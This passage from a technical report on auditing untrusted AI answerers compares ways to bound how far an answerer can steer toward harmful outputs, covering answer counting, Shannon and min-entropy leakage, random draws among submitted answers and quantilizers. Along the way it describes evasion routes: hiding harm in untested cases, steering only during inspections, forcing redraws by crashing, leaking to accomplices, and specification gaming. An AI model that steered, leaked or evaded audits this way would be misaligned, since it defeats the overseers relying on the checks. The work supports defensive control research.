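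Without such limits, no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they always behave alike. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) instead checks whether programs agree on a finite set of automatically generated tests. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) counts two programs as different if they compute different values on the same test inputs. Programs that behave alike always get the same test results, but so can programs that behave differently, so the number of distinct results is a lower bound on the number of behaviours. The second study accepts this error because undercounting can only make a model's output look less varied than it is. An auditor can't accept it, because an answerer could hide a harmful difference in a case that the tests miss.

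Such differences are common even when no adversary writes the program. *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (2025) used a language model to look for inputs on which a program and the reference solution disagree. It found such inputs for 24% of the model-written programs that had passed the unit tests, or 18.7% after allowing for false alarms.

The count can also be meaningless if answers are compared on the wrong property. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) groups programs from 14 language models by which tests they pass and fail. This suits its purpose of finding programs that don't all fail on the same inputs, but it puts every program that passes all the tests into one group, so the log-count for valid answers would be 0 bits. The functional-clustering study assumes that each input has a single correct output, so all fully correct programs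 form one group by definition. That assumption is false for a program that draws up hospital rotas, and for most tasks where steering is a concern.

The number of possible proofs of a theorem ranges from one to infinity, depending on which proofs count as the same. Lean treats any two proofs of the same theorem as equal (proof irrelevance), which gives 0 bits. If any difference in text makes a proof different, the number is infinite unless there is a length limit. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (Nikolaou, 2026) compares 19 measures that lie between these extremes. One classical proposal is to simplify both proofs fully and check whether the results match. In a small proof system that Nikolaou built for the purpose, Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes matched a rearranged version of itself after simplification, but in Lean, differently written versions of the same argument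 never matched.

Nikolaou also ran proofs as programs that take a supposedly complete, finite list of primes and return a prime missing from it. Harry Furstenberg's 1955 proof, written in the language of topology, returned the same prime as Euclid's. A reader would call the two proofs very different, but someone who uses them only to find new primes can't tell them apart. How an auditor should count them depends on how the proofs will be used. If the theorem will only be marked as proved, all valid proofs have the same effect.

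According to Nikolaou, evaluations of AI provers almost always report how often a proof passes, but rarely whether two passing proofs differ. He proposes reporting distinct-proof@k, the number of different proofs in a sample of k, alongside the usual pass rate. Like a log of past answers, such a sample gives only a lower bound on the number of proofs the prover could have produced.

Programmers often reorganise code without changing what it does, and a proof about the old version may then fail. In *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, Mandiga and Li (2026) measured how valid proofs differ in this respect. They produced 458 reorganised versions of programs from 185 tasks, verified in Lean that each behaves like the original, and rechecked the old proofs unchanged. For three AI models that specialise in proofs, they compared each model's first valid proof with a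 reference proof of the same task, which was possible for 21 to 25 short tasks per model. On average, the reference proofs still worked for 43% to 44% of the reorganised versions, and the models' proofs for 59% to 63%.

One example is a program that returns the last digit of a number. A reorganisation moves the program's body into a helper function. The reference proof then fails because simplifying the original definition yields only a call to the helper. A proof from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B still works because it relies on Lean to compute that both versions are equal. Lean accepted both proofs for the original program, so an adversarial answerer could have chosen the one that would fail after the reorganisation.

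Counting answers by their effect on the proofs also gives a small number in these results. A proof either survives or fails on each reorganised version of a task, so three versions allow at most 2³ = 8 patterns. One kind of change, which only gives the program's result a temporary name, broke none of the proofs reported. If one of the three versions uses this change, four patterns remain, or 2 bits. The number of bits doesn't measure how much harm the choice can do. Changing a single name in the proof repaired 58 of 85 eligible failures among the specialised models' proofs, and 51 of 54 among the reference proofs.

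### Methods of counting

Once the auditor has decided which answers count as different, the three main ways to find the number of answers are listing them, sampling candidates, and running a model counter, a program that counts the solutions of a logical formula. Each method suits sets of a different size.

A solver can list every answer in a small set. The auditor writes the checker's rules as a formula, runs the solver to find a solution, adds a condition that excludes that solution, and repeats. Once the solver proves that no solutions are left, the count is exact. If the auditor stops earlier, the count is only a lower bound.

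A search that fails to find another answer also gives only a lower limit on the number of answers. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) describes a method that gives an AI prover several candidate answers to a mathematical problem that should have just one. If Lean accepts proofs for two different answers, the Lean translation of the problem is wrong. If the prover proves only one, it may have missed a second valid answer.

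A very large set is easier to sample than to list in full. The auditor draws candidates at random from a space of known size and multiplies that size by the fraction the checker accepts. This works well if the fraction is sizeable, but if the checker accepts very few candidates, even a long run of draws may contain no valid answer. The result is then only an upper limit on the number of valid answers, usually a loose one. The draws must come from the auditor's own random source, since an answerer can withhold some of its answers.

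A model counter helps with medium-sized sets, which are too large to list and too sparse to sample. An exact counter looks for independent parts of the formula and multiplies their counts. In the ten-night rota, each night has two solutions and no night restricts another, so the counter can compute 2¹⁰ without listing the rotas.

An approximate counter shrinks the set of solutions by adding random conditions. Each condition requires a randomly chosen group of the answer's bits to contain an even or odd number of ones, with a coin toss deciding which, and removes about half of the solutions. After 15 conditions, a set of about a million shrinks to around 32, which a solver can list. Multiplying 32 by 2¹⁵ gives an estimate of about a million. Repeating the process with new random conditions makes a badly wrong estimate unlikely.

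The table compares the methods for answers that are 32-bit strings, of which there are about 4.3 billion. The sampling limits are at 95% confidence.

| Valid answers | Solver, stopped after 1,000 answers | 1,000 random candidates | Approximate model counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (4.17 bits) | Exact | Almost always no hits: at most 23.6 bits | Exact, without extra conditions |
| 2²⁰ (20 bits) | At least 9.97 bits | Usually no hits: at most 23.6 bits | About 20 bits |
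| 2³¹ (31 bits) | At least 9.97 bits | About 30.9 to 31.1 bits | About 31 bits, but possibly slow |

All three methods count answers unless the auditor sets them up to count effects. With a solver, the auditor does this by excluding every answer that has the same effect as the one just found. A model counter can count the distinct values of the variables that describe the outcome and ignore the other variables. If noise or a filter comes between the answer and its effect, the number of outcomes alone may overstate the answerer's control.

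When no formula describes the effects, the auditor can bound the choice by the answer's length. A text of 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 100 allows about 6,644 bits of choice. No answerer can exceed that limit, but a factor of 2^6,644 makes the harm bound far too large to rule anything out.

### Measuring an attacker's influence on a program

Newsome, McCamant and Song applied counting in *Measuring Channel Capacity to Distinguish Undue Influence* (2009) to improve dynamic taint analysis, a technique for detecting attacks on running programs. The analysis labels all data that arrives from the network as tainted and follows it through the program. It raises an alarm if tainted data affects the address of the instruction that the program will jump to next, because an attacker who controls that address can take over the program.

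Harmless input also affects jumps. A server may use a request's number to select one of several routines. Because the label is either present or absent, the alarm can't distinguish a customer who selects a routine from an attacker who can send the program almost anywhere.

Newsome, McCamant and Song replaced the label with a number, the influence of the input on a value. They defined it as the base-2 logarithm of the size of the feasible value set, the set of values that can occur across all possible inputs. This is the log-count applied to jump addresses instead of answers. They left out probabilities because the attacker picks the input, so the analyst has no grounds for assuming a distribution. For a deterministic program, the measure equals the Shannon capacity of the channel from inputs to the value.

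In one of their example programs, an attacker can change all 32 bits of a value but has only 1 bit of influence on it, because the value has just two possibilities. An analyst who counted the affected bits would overstate the attacker's choice by 31 bits. The same mistake is easy to make with long answers, because a single early decision can change every line that follows.

They then measured influence in network servers, including the kinds that the Blaster and SQL Slammer worms attacked. Their tool analyzed the compiled programs, using solvers and model counting to get results that were either exact or within narrow probabilistic limits. The input had at most 4.17 bits of influence on the jump address in legitimate use (18 possible addresses) and at least about 26 bits in the attacks (more than 60 million). Any threshold between these figures would have separated the attacks from the false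 alarms in these tests.

The tool follows only one path through a program, the series of branches taken in the run it examines. A different input might send the program down another branch and produce further addresses, which the tool doesn't count. Its figure is therefore a lower limit on the input's influence over the whole program. This weakness is tolerable in an alarm, because a high figure on one path proves that the attacker has a wide choice. An auditor who wants to bound the harm needs an upper limit and has to count the outcomes on every path.

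Newsome, McCamant and Song also warned that a small feasible set does not guarantee safety. The attacks in their tests stood out because the attacker could choose among millions of addresses, but an attacker may need only one. If one of a server's 18 legitimate routines switches off the password check, an attacker who can choose freely among those 18, a choice of only 4.17 bits, can reach it.

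## When Shannon entropy is the right measure, and when it fails

The log-count is an upper limit on any answerer's choice, however often it gives each answer, but it can be far higher than the choice the answerer uses. If something outside the answerer's control fixes how often each answer occurs, Shannon entropy is lower, and for some purposes it is also a valid upper limit.

### Average information from a fixed distribution

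Let S be something the answerer knows, such as a patient's diagnosis, and let A be its answer. The information that A carries about S is their mutual information. It equals the entropy of A minus the entropy that A still has for someone who knows S. The entropy subtracted can't be negative, so

I(S; A) ≤ H(A).

An answerer reaches this limit if its answer depends only on S, because someone who knows S can then predict the answer. It stays below the limit if its answer also depends on random choices. Smith points out that a program's output can have positive entropy just because the program is random, even if it leaks nothing.

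The answerer that gives the usual rota 99% of the time can therefore pass on at most about 0.18 bits per rota on average. The entropy of several answers together is at most the sum of their separate entropies, so a thousand such rotas carry at most about 181 bits, whereas the log-count allows 10,000. Both limits hold even if the answers depend on one another, but the frequencies must stay the same throughout.

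An accomplice with inside knowledge can't exceed this limit, because extra knowledge never raises the average entropy of the answers. Overall frequencies can therefore be used to bound leakage, even though they didn't reveal the steering in the weekend rota.

A fixed distribution is a realistic assumption for a program whose code an auditor can inspect and whose secret input comes from nature. Even then, the limit applies only to the average. By Bayes' rule, seeing an answer of probability p can multiply the probability of any hypothesis by at most 1/p. Each unusual rota has a probability of one in 102,300, so seeing one could raise a hypothesis from a probability of one in 102,300 to certainty, while the average would still be at most 0.18 bits.

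### Smith's two programs

Smith's 2009 critique of Shannon leakage uses this gap between the average and the single case. He takes a secret number of 8k bits, where k is at least 2 and all values are equally likely, and compares two programs:

- The first outputs the whole number if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise outputs 1.
- The second always outputs the last k + 1 bits of the number.

Neither program uses randomness, so the Shannon leakage is the entropy of the output. The first program outputs 1 in seven-eighths of cases, which contributes (7/8) × log₂(8/7), or about 0.169 bits. In the remaining eighth, it reveals all 8k bits, which contributes k bits. The total is k + 0.169 bits, compared with k + 1 bits for the second program.

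With k = 8, the secret has 64 bits and the figures are as follows:

| | Whole number, one time in eight | Last 9 bits, every time |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon leakage | 8.17 bits | 9 bits |
| Shannon entropy left in the secret | 55.83 bits | 55 bits |
| Chance of guessing the secret in one try | 1/8 | 1 in 2⁵⁵ (about 36 quadrillion) |
| Min-entropy leakage | 61 bits | 9 bits |

The second program is slightly worse by the Shannon figures, but its output gives an observer practically no chance of naming the secret, while the first program's output lets an observer name it one time in eight. Smith's alternative, min-entropy leakage, is the logarithm of the factor by which the output raises the chance of a correct guess. For the first program, that chance rises from 1 in 2⁶⁴ to 1 in 2³, a factor of 2⁶¹.

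The remaining Shannon entropy does limit the chance that a single guess succeeds. By Fano's inequality, the chance of a wrong guess is at least the remaining entropy minus 1, divided by the logarithm of one less than the number of possible secrets. For the 64-bit secret, this gives at least 85.7% for the first program and 84.4% for the second. The first figure is close to the true value of 87.5%, but the second is far too low, since a guess after the second program is almost certain to fail. Smith concluded that the inequality can't be strengthened much in general, because any bound based on the remaining entropy must also hold for programs like the first.

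He was cautious about his own measure too. A third program that always reveals all but the last 3 bits has almost the same min-entropy leakage as the first. If an attacker can try several guesses, the third program is more dangerous, because eight tries are always enough. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the first may be more dangerous, because the attacker can tell when it has the whole secret and can wait until then to guess.

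### The case for Shannon measures

In *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability Measures of Information Flow*, Malacaria (2011) replied that Smith's comparison depends on all secrets being equally likely. If the secret is never divisible by 8, the first program always outputs 1 and reveals nothing, while the second can still help a guesser. Malacaria argued that an assessment of a program's code shouldn't depend on a distribution that isn't part of the code.

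He then compared programs over all distributions of the secret. For programs without randomness, he showed that these statements are equivalent:

- Program P never has a higher Shannon leakage than program Q, whatever the distribution.
- P never gives a better chance than Q of guessing the secret in one try.
- P never leaves a guesser needing fewer tries on average than Q.

All three hold exactly when Q's output determines P's. The measures can therefore disagree only when neither output determines the other, as with Smith's two programs.

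Malacaria's objection matters less when an adversary sets the distribution, because an auditor then wants the worst case. Malacaria notes that for programs without randomness, the largest possible Shannon and min-entropy leakages both equal the logarithm of the number of different outputs. With 64-bit secrets, that is about 61 bits for Smith's first program and 9 bits for his second, which supports Smith's ranking.

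Shannon entropy is easier to justify when information accumulates over repeated use. Malacaria cites a 1970 proof by Nakamura that it is the only measure of a program's output, up to the choice of unit, that meets a short list of conditions. One condition is that the measure of independent outputs together equals the sum of their separate measures. Another is that the measure of two overlapping outputs together is at most the sum of their separate measures minus the measure of what they have in common.

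In one of Smith's examples, a password is equally likely to be any of 2²⁰ values. One test reports whether a guess is correct, and another reports whether the password is larger than the guess. Each has two possible outputs, so each has a min-entropy leakage of 1 bit. But after twenty tests of the first type, an attacker has about one chance in 50,000 of naming the password, while twenty well-chosen tests of the second type identify it for certain. The Shannon leakages differ even for a single test, at about 0.00002 bits for the first type and 1 bit for the second if the guess is in the middle of the range.

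Shannon capacity has similar strengths and weaknesses. *Quantitative Notions of Leakage for One-try Attacks* (Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2009) compares two noisy channels for a secret with three possible values. Both report the true value two thirds of the time. When the report is wrong, the first channel gives either of the other values with equal probability, while the second always gives the same wrong value for a given secret. Their capacities are 1/3 and 2/3 of a bit, but if the secrets are equally likely, both channels raise the chance of guessing correctly in one try from 1/3 to 2/3. The difference in capacity still matters, because someone with two guesses succeeds five times in six with the first channel and every time with the second.

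### A small deficiency and a large harm

Averaging can hide harm, just as it hides the danger of Smith's first program. Suppose a question has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 valid answers, and one of them is harmful. The answerer gives that answer 5% of the time and spreads the other 95% evenly over the rest. The lottery would give the harmful answer about once in a million draws, so the answerer is about 52,000 times as likely as the lottery to give it.

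The Shannon entropy of the answers is about 19.29 bits, and the deficiency is only 0.71 bits. The deficiency is an average over the answers given, so the harmful answer contributes 5% of log₂ 52,429, or 0.78 bits. Every other answer is slightly less likely than in the lottery, and together they reduce the deficiency by 0.07 bits.

An auditor who read 0.71 bits as a limit on the increase in harm would expect a factor of at most 2^0.71, or about 1.6. The true factor is 52,429, about 32,000 times larger. The min-entropy deficiency gives this factor exactly. It depends only on the largest ratio of an answer's probability to its probability under the lottery, and here it is log₂ 52,429, or about 15.7 bits.

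### The weak bound that does hold

A small Shannon deficiency still rules out some behaviour. Suppose uN of the N valid answers cause a harmful event, so that its probability is u in the lottery, and let q be its probability with the actual answerer. We can split the choice into two stages, as Shannon did with his three options. The first decides whether the answer is harmful, and the second picks an answer from the harmful or harmless group.

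The first stage has entropy h(q) = q log₂(1/q) + (1 − q) log₂(1/(1 − q)). The second has at most log₂(uN) bits if the answer is harmful, and at most log₂ N bits otherwise. Weighting these by their probabilities gives

H ≤ h(q) + q log₂(uN) + (1 − q) log₂ N = log₂ N + h(q) − q log₂(1/u).

The deficiency d is log₂ N − H, so

q log₂(1/u) ≤ d + h(q).

A choice between two options has at most 1 bit of entropy, so h(q) ≤ 1, and therefore

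q ≤ (d + 1) / log₂(1/u).

In the example, d is 0.71 and log₂(1/u) is 20, so the probability of the harmful answer is at most 1.71/20, or 8.6%. An auditor can get a tighter bound by keeping h(q) and solving the earlier inequality numerically. This gives 5%, which is the answerer's actual rate, so no answerer with the same deficiency could give the harmful answer more often in this example.

The table gives the figures for other answerers that favour the one harmful answer and spread the rest evenly.

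| Probability of the harmful answer | Increase over the lottery | Min-entropy deficiency (bits) | Shannon deficiency (bits) | Limit from (d + 1)/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,049 times | 10.0 | 0.009 | 5.0% |
| 1% | 10,486 times | 13.4 | 0.12 | 5.6% |
| 5% | 52,429 times | 15.7 | 0.71 | 8.6% |
| 50% | 524,288 times | 19.0 | 9.0 | 50% |
| 100% | 1,048,576 times | 20.0 | 20.0 | No limit |

The simple bound never falls below 5% here, even with a deficiency of zero, because of the 1 in the numerator. The numerical version doesn't have this floor, but to guarantee that the harmful answer turns up less than 0.1% of the time, an auditor would have to measure the entropy precisely enough to show that it is above 19.99 bits out of a possible 20.

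Making the event rarer in the lottery lowers the simple bound only slowly. If the harmful answer were one of 2⁴⁰ instead of one of 2²⁰, the lottery would produce it about a million times less often, but the bound would only halve for the same deficiency. The deficiency must also be calculated conditional on everything the answerer knows. If the event has the same baseline probability in every situation, the average deficiency over the situations is enough.

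Researchers in other fields use the same inequality. *Learners that Use Little Information* (2017) proves a version for learning algorithms, with mutual information in place of the deficiency. In one of its examples, two values are always equal, and each is uniform over n possibilities. If the values were independent, they would match with probability 1/n. Their mutual information is log₂ n, so the bound on the probability of a match is (log₂ n + 1)/log₂ n, only slightly above the true value of 1. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) uses a tighter bound for events known to be likely. If q ≥ c for some c ≥ 1/2, then h(q) ≤ h(c), so h(c) can replace the 1 in the numerator. With c = 0.9, the 1 becomes about 0.47.

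### Persuasion with limited communication

Economists have studied how limits on communication constrain a strategic sender. In a persuasion problem, the sender knows something the receiver doesn't and wants the receiver to act. The sender announces a rule for which message it will send in each case and must follow it. The receiver uses the rule to update its beliefs from the message, then does what is best for itself.

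*Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (Le Treust and Tomala, 2017) describes a firm with many projects, each equally likely to be good or bad. Investors gain 1 from a good project and lose 7 on a bad one, so they approve a project only if it is good with probability at least 7/8. If the firm can send a separate message for each project, it does best to recommend every good project and one in seven of the bad ones. A recommended project is then good with probability exactly 7/8, so the investors approve every recommendation, which amounts to 4/7 of all projects, or 57%.

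If the firm has only half as many two-valued messages as projects, it could report on half of them and get 2/7 of all projects approved. Using each message to recommend both projects in a pair, or neither, raises this to 1/3. Le Treust and Tomala proved that no strategy can get more than about 51.9% approved on average, and that the firm can get as close to this limit as it likes with enough projects. The limit is the best result possible when the mutual information between a project's quality and the message is at most the Shannon capacity per project, here half a bit.

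This limit also holds for a single project, but the firm may then fall far short of it. If noise flips each message 25% of the time and the firm has one message per project, the approval rate approaches 29.8% over many projects. With only one project and one message, the approval rate is zero because the investors' confidence never rises above 75%.

Aybas and Turkel (2019), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, study a single exchange without noise, where the sender has k possible messages. Any one message may be completely precise, so the number of messages is the sender's limit. If we measure the sender's payoff from its lowest possible value, an extra message adds at most 2/(k − 1) times the sender's payoff with k messages.

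The proof takes the best rule with k + 1 messages and merges two of them. Each message belongs to a fraction 2/(k + 1) of the possible pairs, and merging a pair leaves the payoff from the other messages unchanged. The average loss over all pairs is therefore at most that fraction of the payoff, so some merger loses no more than that. The best rule with k messages does at least as well as the merged rule.

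We can compare the two results on one example. A patient has one of eight equally likely conditions, and a consultant will start treatment only if at least 90% sure of the diagnosis. An adviser who knows the condition wants the consultant to start some treatment and doesn't care which. By Aybas and Turkel's formula, an adviser with k messages, for k below 8, succeeds with probability at most (k − 1)/8 divided by 0.9. The formula uses k − 1 because one message has to cover the cases in which the consultant does nothing. By Le Treust and Tomala's theorem, the corresponding figure for many patients is the number of bits available per patient divided by 2.25, the number of bits it takes to make the consultant 90% sure.

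| Messages per patient | Capacity per patient | Highest success rate, one patient | Long-run limit, many patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 14% | 44% |
| 4 | 2 bits | 42% | 89% |
| 8 | 3 bits | 100% | 100% |

Neither limit uses the frequencies of the sender's past messages. Without noise, the Shannon capacity is the logarithm of the number of messages, so both limits depend on that number. The capacity limit still holds for a single exchange, but the limit based directly on the number of messages is much tighter.

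Both results assume that the receiver knows the sender's rule. Investors who believe that the firm recommends only one in seven bad projects will approve whatever it recommends. If the firm secretly starts recommending every project, investors will approve all of them instead of 57%, even though each message is still one bit. An untrusted answerer can change its rule in the same way.

The capacity limit also applies to the average over the problems, even if they differ in importance. Suppose the adviser has three bits for 100 patients, or 0.03 bits per patient. The theorem then limits treatment to about 1.3% of patients on average. But the adviser can use all three bits on one patient and make sure the consultant treats that patient.

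## What min-entropy guarantees, and how to enforce it

Shannon measures use averaging, so a rare harmful answer can go undetected. Min-entropy avoids that averaging, but it can still mislead an auditor who treats it as a measure of how much choice the answerer has.

### A poor measure of choice and a useful floor

An answerer has a min-entropy of 0 bits if it always gives the same rota, even though it may have looked through all 1,024 and picked the most harmful one.

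A rota that never changes has a min-entropy of zero. In *Quantifying information flow using min-entropy*, Smith (2011) uses min-entropy to measure how easily something can be guessed in one try, and an unchanging rota is easy to guess. The zero does not measure how many other rotas the answerer could have given.

High min-entropy restricts an answerer if something keeps it high. If no rota can have a probability above 1/32, the answerer can't count on getting the one it wants. We say there is a *floor* of m bits when no answer can have a probability above 2⁻ᵐ, whatever the answerer knows or wants. A high floor is reassuring, unlike a high log-count, which is a reason to worry.

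### How a floor limits harm

As before, hᵢ is the harm from answer i, which is never negative, and h̄ is the average harm over all N valid answers. With a floor of m bits, the expected harm is

p₁h₁ + … + p_N h_N ≤ 2⁻ᵐ × (h₁ + … + h_N) = (N/2ᵐ) × h̄.

The inequality replaces each probability with the largest value it can have, and the equality holds because the harms add up to N × h̄.

When m = 0, the answerer is unrestricted and the factor is N, the same bound the log-count gives. Each bit added to the floor halves the factor. When m reaches log₂ N, every answer must have probability 1/N, and the answerer does exactly as much harm as the lottery. In the earlier example with 2²⁰ valid answers, a floor of 19 bits would limit the one harmful answer to twice its lottery probability, whereas a Shannon deficiency of less than 1 bit allowed it to be 52,000 times as likely as in the lottery.

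Dodis and Yu (2012), in *Overcoming Weak Expectations*, proved this inequality for cryptographic keys. Designers usually calculate an attacker's chance of success by assuming that keys are perfectly random, but real keys may come from fingerprints or physical noise. If a key's min-entropy is d bits below its length, an attack that succeeds with probability ε against perfectly random keys succeeds with probability at most 2ᵈ × ε against this key. Here d is the min-entropy deficiency, or log₂ N − m in the notation of this report.

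One of their examples is a code that proves a message is genuine. The key is two numbers, a and b, and the sender attaches the tag a·x + b, computed in a finite field, to the message x. With a perfect 128-bit key, someone who has seen one tagged message can forge another with probability 2⁻⁶⁴. If the key is 10 bits short of perfect, the probability is at most 2⁻⁵⁴. Other cryptographers had already derived such limits for this code by redoing the whole security proof for imperfect keys, which the inequality makes unnecessary.

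No weaker condition on the probabilities gives the same bound for every kind of harm. If some answer had a probability above 2⁻ᵐ, the expected harm would exceed the bound in the case where that answer causes a harm of 1 and all others cause none. When 2ᵐ is a whole number, the exact worst-case expected harm is the average harm of the 2ᵐ most harmful answers, because the answerer maximizes expected harm by giving each of them the highest probability allowed, 2⁻ᵐ.

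### Harm that can be negative

Dodis and Yu use the one-time pad to show why harm must not take negative values. The pad encrypts a message by XORing each bit with a bit of a random key. If the first bit of the key is always 0 and the rest are random, the deficiency is only 1 bit, but the first bit of the message goes out unencrypted.

An attacker who guesses that bit is right half the time with a perfect key and every time with this one. If we measure harm as the attacker's lead over a coin toss, its average rises from 0 to 1/2, which is not a multiple of 0. The inequality doesn't apply to this measure because the lead is negative (−1/2) for the half of all keys where the guess is wrong. It does apply to the probability of a correct guess, which is never negative and rises from 1/2 to 1, the factor of 2 that one bit allows.

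For quantities that can be negative, Dodis and Yu derive another bound from *collision entropy*, the Rényi entropy of order 2, which is log₂(1/(p₁² + … + p_N²)). If it is at most d bits below log₂ N, the expected value can't be further from zero than

√(2ᵈ × the average of hᵢ²).

Suppose half of the rotas lose the hospital £100 and the other half gain it £100. The average loss is zero, but the average squared loss is 10,000, so with d = 1 the expected loss is at most about £141. The true worst case is £100, which occurs when the answerer spreads its answers evenly over the losing rotas. In *Optimal Overcoming Weak Expectations*, Skorski (2017) later examined how little randomness security bounds of this type require, and found that a version of collision entropy that tolerates small changes in the distribution is both sufficient and necessary.

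### A floor in every situation

Like the deficiency, the floor must account for everything the answerer knows. Cryptographers often use an average instead. Dodis and Yu define the average min-entropy of a key by taking the probability of its most likely value in each situation, averaging these probabilities, and taking the logarithm of the result.

This average can understate how much an answerer can steer. Suppose 1% of rotas coincide with an inspection, and the answerer knows which. It chooses the other 99% by tossing coins, but always gives the same harmful rota when there is an inspection. The average probability of the most likely rota is 0.99/1,024 + 0.01, or about 1.1%, so the average min-entropy is 6.5 bits. If the rota does harm only during inspections, the answerer causes harm in every inspection, whereas the lottery would cause it in one out of 1,024. That is a 1,024-fold increase,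 although the average seems to limit steering to a factor of about 11.

The average version gives a valid bound if the lottery's expected harm is the same in every situation. Otherwise, the auditor needs a floor that holds in each situation.

### Drawing one of k submitted answers

An auditor can enforce a min-entropy floor without trusting the answerer. The answerer must submit k different valid answers, and a trusted randomiser picks one uniformly. No answer can then have a probability above 1/k, even if the answerer chooses its list at random. The floor is therefore log₂ k bits, and the most by which steering can multiply the harm falls from N to N/k. If the answerer must submit 32 of 1,024 valid rotas, the floor is 5 bits and steering can multiply the harm by at most 32.

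The answerer's best strategy is to submit the k most harmful answers, so the protection depends on how many answers are harmful. The table gives the highest probability of harm an answerer can achieve with the 1,024 rotas.

| Rotas submitted | Floor (bits) | Factor N/k | 1 harmful rota | 32 harmful rotas | 512 harmful rotas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 32 | 5 | 32 | 3.1% | 100% | 100% |
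| 64 | 6 | 16 | 1.6% | 50% | 100% |
| 512 | 9 | 2 | 0.2% | 6.3% | 100% |
| 1,024 | 10 | 1 | 0.1% | 3.1% | 50% |

The last column covers the choice of doctor for a single inspection night. Half of all rotas have the wrong doctor on that night, so the answerer can submit a list made up entirely of such rotas unless it has to submit more than 512. The draw protects well against harm that few answers cause, but hardly at all when many answers cause it.

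The draw also limits leakage. Even someone who knows everything the answerer knows, including its list, has log₂ k bits of uncertainty about which rota the randomiser will pick. The drawn rota can therefore carry at most log₂ N − log₂ k bits about what the answerer knows. When k is 32, this limit is 5 bits instead of 10.

This limit fails if an accomplice can see the whole list. There are about 2²⁰² ways to choose 32 rotas out of 1,024, so the list can carry about 202 bits, or 319 if the accomplice also sees the order in which the answerer submitted them. The randomiser should delete the 31 rejected rotas without showing them to anyone.

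An honest answerer has to produce k answers too, and the hospital gets a random one instead of the best. The arrangement also depends on how the auditor compares the answers, who controls the draw and what happens after a refusal.

**The submissions must differ in their effects.** If the randomiser compares only the text, the answerer can submit the same harmful rota in 32 layouts, and the draw will select that rota whichever layout it picks. Converting each rota to ten binary digits, one per night, and rejecting repeats prevents this. For programs, the auditor can require the k submissions to give different results on a fixed set of tests. But N must still include behaviours that differ only on untested inputs, and all k programs may do the same harm on one of those inputs.

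If the answerer can predict that the randomiser will pick the seventeenth rota, it puts the harmful one in seventeenth place and the factor returns to N. The draw must therefore come after the answerer has committed to its list, and from a source it can neither read nor influence. The draw must also be final, because an answerer that can force a new one, for example by making the system crash, gets more chances. With 32 rotas and up to ten draws, its probability of getting the rota it wants rises from about 3% to 1 − (31/32)¹⁰, or about 27%.

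**Refusal.** The floor applies only to valid answers, so an answerer can still refuse with probability 1. Let r be the harm from a refusal, which might leave the ward using last month's rota. If the answerer must choose whether to refuse before the draw, the expected harm is at most the larger of r and (N/k) × h̄. If it can refuse after seeing the result, the bound is the sum of the two. The average harm in the cases it does answer may then be much higher than the bound. For example, an answerer that refuses whenever the draw produces a harmless rota does harm in every case it answers, even though no rota had a probability above 1/32.

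Research on combining AI models also treats refusal as a separate outcome. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) lets a combined system abstain and bounds its risk at R times that of a safe baseline distribution. Its best methods all use the same distribution when they answer, and differ only in how often they abstain. An adversary can leak at most log(R + 1) bits more than the safe distribution does. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), argues that frequent abstention makes the method less useful, and proposes a variant that always answers after a limited number of rejections.

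A hospital that needs a rota every time can have trusted staff fill any gaps in the answerer's list. As long as all k rotas are different, none has a probability above 1/k of being chosen, even if the answerer supplied only one of them.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a similar draw for a different purpose in a paper presented in 2016. She worried about AI systems that pursue a goal as effectively as possible and cause damage that the goal doesn't mention, such as a system that crashes the stock market while trying to make money on it. Her alternative is the *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that it starts from a baseline distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected usefulness and picks at random from the top fraction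 q.

Actions within the top fraction keep their relative weights, so each becomes 1/q times as likely as in the baseline. An action that straddles the cut-off gets whatever probability remains, which is no more than that, and all lower-ranked actions get none. If bᵢ is the baseline probability of action i, then pᵢ ≤ bᵢ/q. For any cost cᵢ that is never negative, it follows that

p₁c₁ + … + p_N c_N ≤ (1/q) × (b₁c₁ + … + b_N c_N).

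A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% therefore causes at most 10 times the baseline's average harm, and one that picks from the top 1% causes at most 100 times. Dodis and Yu's inequality is the special case in which every bᵢ is 1/N and 1/q equals N/2ᵐ. An answerer that submits its k favourite answers, from which one is drawn uniformly at random, is a quantilizer with q = k/N, even if its favourites are the most harmful answers.

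The same draw works with other baselines. The answerer submits a set of answers whose baseline probabilities add up to at least q, and the randomiser draws from the set in proportion to those probabilities.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy does better under the same cost limit. If expected cost must stay within 1/q times the baseline for every possible cost function, no action can have more than 1/q times its baseline probability, since all the cost might come from that action. The quantilizer is the most useful strategy within these limits because it gives each action the most probability allowed, starting with the best, until the probabilities add up to 1.

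*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) extends the analysis to cases where an action's unstated effects can be good as well as bad. If the possible benefit has an upper limit, a weaker guarantee still holds. If it has no limit, large hidden benefits can mask equally large hidden losses in the baseline, and Carey proved that only copying the baseline exactly gives any guarantee.

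Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks where the stated goal differed from what the designer wanted. In a pinball game, for example, a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer regards as cheating. On all three tasks, systems trained to maximise the stated goal exploited the difference, and the quantilizers did better by the designer's standard. The most selective quantilizer did much better than imitating human players on one task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. One of those two was pinball, the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee. The quantilizers learned from samples of human play and only approximated the distribution in the theorem.

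As with the lottery, the bound is only as good as the baseline. If the baseline gives an action probability zero, no finite factor can bound how much more likely the system is to take it, so a system that takes it can do unlimited harm relative to the baseline. A baseline built from past rotas would give probability zero to every valid rota that nobody had used.

### Why past answers can't establish a floor

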